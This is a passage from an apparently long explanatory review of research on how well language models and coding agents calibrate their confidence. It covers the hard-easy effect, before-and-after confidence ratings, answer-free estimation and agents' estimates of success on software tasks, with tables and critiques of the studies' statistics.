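With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The reasoning models judged their chances much better than the chat models did. Their average confidence was 53.5% against a true chance of 54.2%, while the chat models' was 66.5% against 52.8%. The correlation between confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

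Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check for this, and it flagged strong signs of memorization in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. It flagged almost none in Sonnet 3.7's answers or its own. On answers without such signs, these two Claude models still had a lower ECE than any chat model, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation. However, Sonnet 4 is not an ideal judge because it was also one of the models being tested.

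Chat models also rounded more often, giving a multiple of 5% in 91% of their ratings, compared with 61% for reasoning models. But rounding to the nearest 5% changes a rating by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain an error of 25 points.

### How a weak response to difficulty produces overconfidence

Psychologists have known about the hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues call its demonstration in AI novel, but *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* had already compared GPT-4o with people across levels of difficulty in 2025 and found that GPT-4o's confidence was less sensitive to difficulty. When confidence changes less with difficulty, the swing between overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is larger.

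Suppose a model's confidence always equals 0.60 plus 0.35 times its true chance of success.

| True chance of success | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 77.5% | 27.5 points |
| 25% | 68.8% | 43.8 points |

The model's confidence matches its success rate at about 92%. It is overconfident at lower success rates and underconfident at higher ones. Its ratings rise and fall with its success rate, but by too little. A researcher who gave it only hard tests would find it consistently overconfident, even though the formula has no term for a wish to impress. The same researcher would find it underconfident on very easy tests.

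Michael and colleagues attribute such a weak response to noise, an explanation they take from research on people. Someone with only a vague impression of a question's difficulty is right to rely partly on how they usually perform. Suppose the invented model normally gets 92.3% of its questions right. If it gives that usual rate a weight of 65% and its impression of the current question 35%, and the impression is correct on average, the formula above follows, because 0.65 × 0.923 is 0.60. The model would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on average over its usual mix of questions, but it would be overconfident on a test harder than it is used to.

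Noise has a similar effect at the ends of the scale. If the true chance is close to 100%, a rating can be far too low but only slightly too high, and the opposite is true near 0%.

A hard-easy effect can also come from the way researchers sort questions by difficulty. If they label questions hard because a model did badly on them, they will include some on which it was merely unlucky, and this will make it look overconfident. LifeEval avoids this problem because it bases difficulty on the life tables rather than the model's results.

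The true chance of success rose by 82 points from LifeEval's narrowest margin to its widest, while average confidence rose by 46. Confidence therefore rose by 0.56 points for each point of success, compared with 0.35 for the invented model. The paper also gives the increase in overconfidence for each point of added difficulty, which would be 0.65 for the invented model. It was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.327 for Sonnet 4, 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.996 for Haiku 3, whose confidence barely depended on difficulty.

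### What noise leaves unexplained

The noise account doesn't explain why confidence would rise after answering. Answering doesn't make the questions harder, and a model that has seen them should rely less on its usual success rate, which should bring its estimate closer to its actual score. In the Carnegie Mellon sketch task, Gemini's estimate was far too high beforehand and rose further afterward.

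Noise alone also doesn't explain why models differ in their general level of confidence. Haiku 3 and GPT-4o guessed almost equally well on LifeEval, but Haiku's average confidence was 20 points higher. Noise could account for this only if Haiku also started with a higher estimate of its usual success rate, which would itself need explaining. Michael and colleagues say that overconfidence has causes besides noise. They point to "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model doesn't know it lacks, and to training on human preferences, which may reward a confident tone.

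Models aren't overconfident on some very hard questions. The benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues includes 50 four-option questions that nobody could answer without special access to the facts, such as the color of a certain street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models usually stated 25% confidence, the rate expected from guessing, and the better ones were underconfident because they were right more often than that. The invented model would have stated 69%. Models can therefore lower their confidence a lot when they recognize that a question is unanswerable. But failing to notice difficulty can't be the only problem, because LifeEval states its margin openly and most chat models still responded weakly to it.

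### Larger models and answer options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models 4,326 short factual questions, first without answer options and then with four. The larger models had lower calibration errors, and the options helped every model.

| Model | Accuracy without options | ECE | Accuracy with options | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
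| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 |

The two remaining models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, had results close to those of Llama 3.1 8B.

Calibration probably improved mostly because the models got more answers right, not because they became much better at judging their answers. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. This gives about 80% for GPT-4o and 85% for Llama 3.1 8B without answer options, and 77% and 81% with them. These estimates are rough, partly because some models left many questions unanswered when they had no options. Still, accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while confidence apparently fell by only a few.

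In Chhikara's results, GPT-4o lost a smaller share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B when shown wrong options. It lost about 9% of some 1,520, while Llama lost about 30% of some 207. Chhikara nevertheless concludes that larger models are more easily distracted by wrong options, because GPT-4o lost 137 right answers and Llama only 62. That comparison doesn't account for how many more right answers GPT-4o had to lose.

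### Have more accurate models become better calibrated?

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives accuracy and calibration error for more than 50 entries on 2,500 expert-level questions. The calibration error resembles ECE, but it squares the gap in each group before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The exam includes only questions that several leading models of the time failed to answer correctly. Such a test should produce high overconfidence, given the hard-easy effect.

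When the exam first appeared, the models scored below 10% with calibration errors above 80%. In November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Some of the drop in calibration error follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that stated 95% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 95 minus its accuracy, so its error would shrink as its accuracy rose, even though its confidence never changed. The last column of the table gives this figure for comparison.

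| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 51% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |

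The top entry and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on calibration as a model that always stated 95%. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 Pro did clearly better. Accuracy doesn't determine calibration. The second-highest entry had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.5%, but a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Errors in the answer key may make all these models look somewhat more overconfident than they are. Scale Labs says that the Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with it, now releases a separate version that it keeps updating and cleaning up.

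Progress over time has also been uneven. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page of August 2025, the most accurate entry had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. By November 2026, the top accuracy had more than doubled, but the leader's calibration error had fallen by only 11 points. Another 2025 entry, with 20.3% accuracy, already had a lower calibration error (34%) than the 2026 leader.

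Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed that these two models had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. This fits o3's results elsewhere, since a model that gives low ratings looks well calibrated on a very hard exam and underconfident on school reading questions. A single test therefore can't show whether a model adjusts its confidence to the difficulty.

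Other tests of 2026 models also give mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103, and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and always stating 25% confidence. The newer but smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting, and 0.121 with high effort. A lower Brier score can reflect more correct answers as well as better-matched confidence ratings, so these comparisons don't isolate calibration. The human baseline, 0.105, came from a single volunteer with internet access, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

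In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested AI agents on question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly overconfident, though more accurate than most models in these comparisons. In the test's simpler condition, it gave 123 answers a confidence of 90–100%, with an average of 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and measured an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus was only 41% accurate, so a model can do badly on a hard test without being severely overconfident.

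Greater accuracy has therefore lowered calibration errors on hard exams, but it hasn't reliably made models better at matching their confidence to their chances of being right. Some models have improved at this, while others of similar accuracy have not.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Item ratings also don't establish which kind of overconfidence a model has. Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did, overplacement is wrongly thinking that one performed better than others, and overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are correct.

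On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but tend to believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. This would happen if people adjusted their estimates of others' scores for difficulty even less than they adjusted their estimates of their own. Someone who scores 3 out of 10 on a hard quiz might estimate 5 for themselves and 6 for everyone else.

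A confidence rating for a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer also means overestimating one's chance of being right. Researchers can separate them by asking for an estimate of the total score and then asking how certain that estimate is. For example, a student who is sure she failed an exam that she passed has underestimated her score but is overprecise.

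The LifeEval averages suggest that the models adjusted their confidence too little for the width of the margin. They were too confident with the one-year margin and not confident enough with the 20-year one. Overprecision alone does not seem to explain this, because a model that expected ages at death to vary too little would be too confident with every margin.

Don Moore, a Berkeley psychologist and co-author of the LifeEval study, has designed two direct comparisons of people and models. The Social Science Prediction Platform's page *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes one in which both guess how others answered survey questions, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own and others' scores. This design can measure all three kinds of overconfidence. The platform, which collects forecasts of a study's results before researchers release them,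 was accepting forecasts for this one until 30 November 2026, and the page gave no results in late October.

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) outlines the other study, which focuses on overprecision. People and models spread their belief over the possible answers instead of giving a single confidence figure. They are overprecise if the distributions they give have a smaller average distance from the center than the true distribution. Forecasts for the study closed in June 2026, but its abstract describes only the plan.

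## The same question rated before and after the answer

Michael and colleagues collected each confidence rating together with an answer or after it, so their results can't show whether answering changes a model's confidence. In July 2026, Kale tested this by having models rate their confidence on each question both before and after answering it. The later ratings were better in almost every comparison, but usually only slightly.

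### Kale's three prompts

The first prompt shows the model a question and asks how likely it is to answer correctly. It tells the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about how complex the reasoning is, how many steps it takes and how it could go wrong. The model must reply with only a percentage. The second prompt repeats the question, and the model solves it. The third prompt tells the model that it has already answered and asks for the probability that its answer is correct, again as only a percentage.

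Kale used nine public question sets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA test factual knowledge. RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA test logic and common sense. GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH test mathematics, from school word problems to competition problems. Two of the seven models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company's service. The other five were open models, which anyone can download. They were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, and Qwen3 in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

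The earlier rating is normally at a disadvantage because it has to cover every answer the model might give. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, its best possible rating beforehand gets an average Brier score of 0.21, whereas a perfect judge of the finished answer would score 0. All the models ran at temperature zero, which makes the comparison fairer. A model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so the earlier rating doesn't have this disadvantage.

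### Many small gains and one large one

Each cell gives the value before answering and then the value after it. A lower ECE and a higher AUROC are better.

| Model | ECE, facts | ECE, logic | ECE, math | AUROC, facts | AUROC, logic | AUROC, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
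| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
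| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

ECE fell in 19 of the 21 comparisons. It stayed the same for Qwen3 7B on facts and rose slightly for Claude on facts. AUROC rose in every comparison except Claude on logic. Most of the changes are about as small as the uncertainty in the figures, so the agreement among the models is stronger evidence than any single result. That agreement is still weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would give, because the models worked on the same question sets.

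The largest improvement was in the closed models' average for mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Claude accounts for about nine tenths of the rise in AUROC. Before answering, its ratings didn't separate the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't (0.50), but afterwards they did so fairly well (0.79). GPT-5.4's AUROC rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. The median gain in AUROC across all 21 comparisons was 0.04.

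On facts, the closed models' average ECE did not change. The open models improved as much on facts as on mathematics, with ECE falling from 0.33 to 0.27 and AUROC rising from 0.61 to 0.66. But their ratings after answering were still poor. On logic, their average ECE after answering was 0.35 and their AUROC 0.59, so their confidence would be little help to a user deciding which answers to check.

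The later rating takes about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computing as the earlier one because the model has to write the answer first, so Kale went on to train probes that predict the later rating before the model answers. If the user wants the answer anyway, the later rating adds only one short prompt.

### The exception on logic puzzles

*Beyond Calibration*, also by Kale, reports results for the same two closed models on 750 questions from TriviaQA, 500 from an online mathematics forum and 400 RiddleBench puzzles. But 22 of its 24 values for ECE and AUROC round to the same numbers as in the July paper, although the two papers describe different questions and prompts. These papers should therefore count as one set of results for these models, not as a replication, and it is unclear which questions the results come from.

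The two values that differ are both for ECE on logic. GPT-5.4's ECE before answering is 0.48 in *Beyond Calibration* and 0.38 in the July paper. Claude's ECE after answering is 0.47 in *Beyond Calibration* and 0.27 in the July paper. Both pairs differ only in the first decimal place, which suggests copying errors. Claude's calibration on logic got much worse after answering if the *Beyond Calibration* value is correct, but slightly better if the July value is.

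Claude's calibration on logic puzzles probably got worse after it answered. *Beyond Calibration* also reports that Claude's Brier score rose from 0.316 to 0.456. GPT-5.4's ratings with an ECE of around 0.3 had Brier scores of 0.31 to 0.33, so 0.456 would be unusually high for an ECE of 0.27. When Claude worked on the same puzzles in Marathi, its ECE rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Claude's AUROC on logic also fell in both papers. Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty, but did not test this, for example by comparing long solutions with short ones.

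*Beyond Calibration* also limited the models' output to 450 tokens, or a few hundred words, which may have cut off some solutions before the final answer. A model can't predict this when it rates the question beforehand, but the cutoff is visible when it gets its answer back. Some of the improvement after answering may therefore come from detecting unfinished solutions, which is much easier than finding mistakes in finished ones.

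One test in the paper adds new evidence, using 201 questions about local events that native speakers wrote in Marathi, such as in which neighborhood a court had halted tree felling. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.42 before answering to 0.29 afterwards, and Claude's fell from 0.38 to 0.26. AUROC rose by about 0.06 for both, but only to 0.58 and 0.62 respectively. The later ratings were better even on these short factual questions, where there is little reasoning to check.

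Kale also examined 200 wrong answers and found that confidence generally fell after answering. In those containing invented facts, it fell from 84% to 76%, still the highest of the three kinds of error Kale distinguished. That ranking follows partly from the definition of this category, which required the model to have stated the invented facts confidently. Answering therefore made the models somewhat less overconfident about these questions, but this result doesn't show what happened to confidence in right answers. The best evidence on that comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that *CALIBER* trained to give both ratings. On question sets unlike its training material, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after right answers and fell by 3.6 after wrong ones.

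### Estimates without answers

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, reports an apparently opposite result. Models were less overconfident when they did not have to answer. In the paper's method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering any. In a separate prompt, the model gets the same questions and has to give only the letters of the correct options.

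The researchers compared this with several other methods. The most useful comparison is with a "quiz-like" prompt that asks the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. Both methods produce a total estimate with the questions in view, but only the quiz-like prompt has the model answer them first.

The three main models were Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert levels. The averages in this table come from the paper's results for each subject and level.

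| Model | ECE without answering | ECE after answering | Expert questions, without answering | Expert questions, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.145 | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.387 | 0.161 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4o | 0.132 | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.281 |

The paper appears to swap the overall averages for Claude and GPT-4o. It reports that the answer-free method cut GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4% compared with ordinary confidence ratings, but that figure fits Claude's results. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

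Below expert level, GPT-4o's two averages were almost the same (0.120 without answering and 0.128 after answering). On college biology, where the models got about 90% right, the answer-free method was much worse for Llama and Claude. Llama's ECE was 0.171 without answering and 0.050 after answering, and Claude's was 0.171 and 0.079. The researchers acknowledge that their method can make models underconfident on easy questions.

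For some other models, the paper also gives average estimates, which show the direction of the error. These are the results on expert physics questions.

| Model | Right answers | Estimate without answering | Estimate after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 53% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34–37% | 72% | 93% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35–36% | 71% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42–43% | 74% | 81% |

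All four models were overconfident either way, but more so after answering. The difference was even larger for GPT-4o on 100 short factual questions that had no answer options. It got 36% right, and its average confidence was 78% after answering but only 25% without answering. The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the estimates made without answering. That can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here.

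The quiz-like prompt didn't ask for item ratings, but the models gave high totals after answering. This suggests that models can overestimate their totals without rating each item, although item ratings may have contributed to the high totals that Cash and colleagues found.

### Lower estimates and greater sensitivity

The answer-free estimates from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet changed little with the models' accuracy, so these models may have done better on hard questions simply because the estimates were lower. GPT-4o's estimates fell more steeply as questions got harder, so the method also seems to have made its estimates more responsive to difficulty.

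People's estimates still followed difficulty more closely, but the comparison is rough. The human data come from Moore and Healy's experiments. The researchers testing the models couldn't obtain the original questions, so they used different ones. Differences between the quizzes could explain some of the gap between GPT-4o and people.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the models to estimate scores for an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and to answer the questions in each role. The estimates were higher for experts and lower for laypeople, but the models were about equally accurate in each role. An estimate made without seeing an answer therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes the person answering.

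The researchers suggest that producing facts takes up so much of the model's processing that it falls back on a standard level of confidence, but they say the mechanism remains unclear. When they tested GPT-4o with groups of five questions or a shuffled order, the results changed little. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one arrangement of questions, but they don't test the explanation. Some subjects had only about 100 questions, which means about ten estimates, so the results for single subjects are uncertain.

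### Why totals can get worse while item ratings improve

Model age can't fully explain why the results of Kale's study, which includes newer models, differ from those of Cash and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo date from 2024 and are older than some of the chatbots in the Carnegie Mellon studies, but their ratings also improved in all three subjects after they answered. Age could still account for part of the difference, because no model took both kinds of test.

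A better explanation is that total estimates and item ratings measure different things. Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 12 right. Its item ratings could improve while their sum moves further from 12.

| | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| First group of ten | Rated 90%, 6 right | Rated 95%, 9 right |
| Second group of ten | Rated 40%, 6 right | Rated 60%, 3 right |
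| ECE | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Sum of the ratings | 13 | 15.5 |

Before answering, the model is too confident about one group and not confident enough about the other. The errors nearly cancel out, so the sum is only one question too high. After answering, the model separates right answers from wrong ones much better, and its ECE is lower. But it is now overconfident about both groups, so the sum is 3.5 questions too high.

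Both findings can therefore be true, even for the same model and questions, but whether this happened is conjecture. ECE only limits how large the average error can be. Claude's ECE of 0.08 on facts means its ratings after answering were at most 8 points too high or too low on average, equivalent to 1.6 questions in 20. GPT-5.4's ECE of 0.32 on mathematics would allow an average error of up to 6.4 questions in 20, in either direction.

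The answer-free experiments partly test this explanation. Ordinary item ratings, which the models gave along with their answers, had an average ECE of 0.27 for Llama 3 70B, 0.33 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.23 for GPT-4o. Totals after answering had similar errors, so the severe miscalibration was not limited to totals. But *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* has no item ratings from before the answer, the kind that did worse in Kale's study. It therefore shows that answering can make totals worse, but not whether it would have improved the same models' item ratings.

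Written reasoning may also matter, since it gives a model more to check. Kale's models wrote out their solutions and then saw them again, whereas the models in the main answer-free tests wrote only option letters. Claude's large gain on mathematics fits this explanation, but its decline on logic doesn't. The open models' results don't fit either, because their AUROC rose more on facts than on mathematics. None of these studies varied how much of its own answer a model got back, so this explanation remains untested.

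### How balanced samples can favor the later rating

Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a sample. This selection can lower the ECE of later ratings relative to earlier ones even if both are equally well calibrated on ordinary questions.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Before answering, it rates every question 90%, so its ECE is 0. After answering, it rates 800 answers 98%, of which 784 are right, and the other 200 answers 58%, of which 116 are right, so its ECE is still 0. A researcher then randomly discards right answers until they make up 65% of the sample. The earlier rating of 90% is now 25 points too high, giving an ECE of 0.25. The later ratings have an ECE of only 0.18 because they carry some information about which answers are wrong. They now look better calibrated by 0.07, more than most of the improvements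 Kale found, although neither set of ratings had any calibration error on the original questions.

Randomly discarding right answers doesn't systematically change AUROC, because the ones that remain are a random sample of them all. The consistent rise in AUROC is therefore better evidence that models gain information from their answers than the fall in ECE is. Kale doesn't compare balanced samples with ordinary ones, so we don't know how much balancing affected the open models' ECE.

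The closed models' results may not come from balanced samples. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude's ratings before answering factual questions had a Brier score of 0.119 and an AUROC of 0.66. If 65% of its answers had been right, a constant rating of 65% would have scored about 0.23, and ratings that separated right answers from wrong ones so weakly could hardly have cut that score in half. Claude must therefore have gotten far more than 65% right. If the matching figures in the July paper come from the same answers, balancing can't explain Claude's results on factual questions.

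### What the prompts leave in view

The studies also differ in what the model can see when it makes each judgment. Kale showed each question from the start, while the Carnegie Mellon chatbots gave their first total without seeing the questions. The chatbots therefore had more to learn from answering, which makes their failure to improve harder to explain. They could also still see their earlier rating, which Kale's final prompt left out. A model might stick to a number it can see, but none of these experiments compared chats with and without the earlier ratings.

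Kale's first prompt also includes an instruction to consider how the model could fail, but the last prompt doesn't. That reminder might lower the first rating, so some of the change after answering could come from the wording. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask the same models for item ratings and totals on the same questions, both before and after answering. The wording would have to match, and the models couldn't see their earlier ratings.

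## Agents estimating their success before, during and after long tasks

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It normally sees the result of each step, so it has much more to look back at than a chatbot that has finished a quiz, which has little more than the questions and its own answers. After repairing a program, an agent may have a record of the files it read, the commands that failed, the error messages and the tests it ran.

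This record is the closest thing a model has to the experience cues that people use. Even its length helps predict success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a small agent on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

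Agents can also use facts stated explicitly in the record. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a finished task had taken. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew fivefold and GPT-6 Astra's grew 2.5-fold. But the record has no entry for whether the work is correct. The closest evidence is the agent's own tests, which cover only what the agent thought to check.

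*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a step from confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. An agent can have well-calibrated confidence in every step and still misjudge its chance of completing the task. Suppose a task needs 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance is higher if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes.

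### Three views of the same coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of success made before, during and after coding tasks. The researchers randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems in real software projects. Solutions in the collection change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 spent up to about 15 minutes on each task. GPT solved 35%, Claude 27% and Gemini 22%.

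The estimates came from separate copies of the same model, not from the copy that did the work.

| Stage | What the estimator saw | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The task description and the original code | Whether an attempt would succeed |
| During | The record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps | Whether this attempt would succeed |
| After | The task description, the finished patch (the proposed code changes) and the changed code | Whether the patch was correct |
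| After, with the bug-finding prompt | The same as above | What was wrong with the patch, and then whether it was correct |

The estimators could read and search files but couldn't run code or tests. The one that judged the finished patch had access to the result but not to the errors and false starts that led to it, so its task was closer to reviewing someone else's code than to looking back on its own attempt.

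| Model and true success rate | Stage | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, bug-finding | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, bug-finding | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
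| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, bug-finding | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All three models were very overconfident before and after the work. Gemini's estimates after the work averaged 77%, but only 22% of the patches succeeded. These nine sets of estimates all had Brier scores above 0.25, so rating every task at 50% would have scored better.

Favoritism toward a model's own work can't explain this, because in a check on 25 tasks Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

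The estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. The evidence for this is weak. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 beforehand (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterward (0.46 to 0.70), and no single model's difference was significant. Kaddour and colleagues point out that all three differences go in the same direction, but three independent comparisons would do that by chance one time in four, and these were not independent because they used the same tasks.

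The researchers suggest that a finished patch leads the reviewer to focus on how plausible it looks rather than how hard the task is. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer called the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. One example can't establish the explanation, and the study did not test it separately.

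The paper also concludes that estimates made after the work were less well calibrated than those made before it, but its figures support this only for GPT. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.66, and Claude's barely changed.

### Doubt during the work

The estimates made during the work fell steeply.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
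| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and consider it uninformative because confidence fell about as much in attempts that eventually succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose as the work went on.

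With a quarter of the steps left, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, but the copy of Claude that saw only the finished patches estimated 61%. Unfinished work may look less promising, and the estimator's instructions to look for signs of confusion may also have encouraged doubt.

The falling estimates had some of the lowest calibration errors in the study. ECE was 0.19 for GPT at the 75% mark and for Claude halfway through. Both errors are lower than the bug-finding prompt's, although the paper describes that prompt as giving the best calibration. At those points, however, the estimates were hardly more informative than earlier ones, and they separated successes from failures little better than guessing.

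### Asking the reviewer for bugs

With the ordinary prompt, the reviewer estimates the probability that the patch is correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer is instructed to find problems. It explores the surrounding code, looks for cases the patch doesn't handle, and reports what it finds before giving a probability.

Bug-finding reviewers gave average estimates 12 to 15 percentage points lower than ordinary reviewers did. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was also lower, by 28% for GPT, 35% for Claude and about 20% for Gemini. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, while bug-finding reviewers did so for 45%. The average bug-finding review took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review.

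One patch was supposed to make a library website return an additional book identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after following the data further and noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

If the prompt usually worked this way, it would lower confidence in failed patches more than in successful ones. GPT's estimates fell almost equally, by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones. Claude's fell by 16 and 8 points, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, which suggests that these two models found real faults, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

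For GPT, statistically correcting the ordinary estimates worked better than the prompt. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past estimates and known results, then uses it to make each estimate more realistic. This reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01. But GPT's estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so such a correction can do little more than move nearly every estimate close to 35%, which doesn't show which patches need checking.

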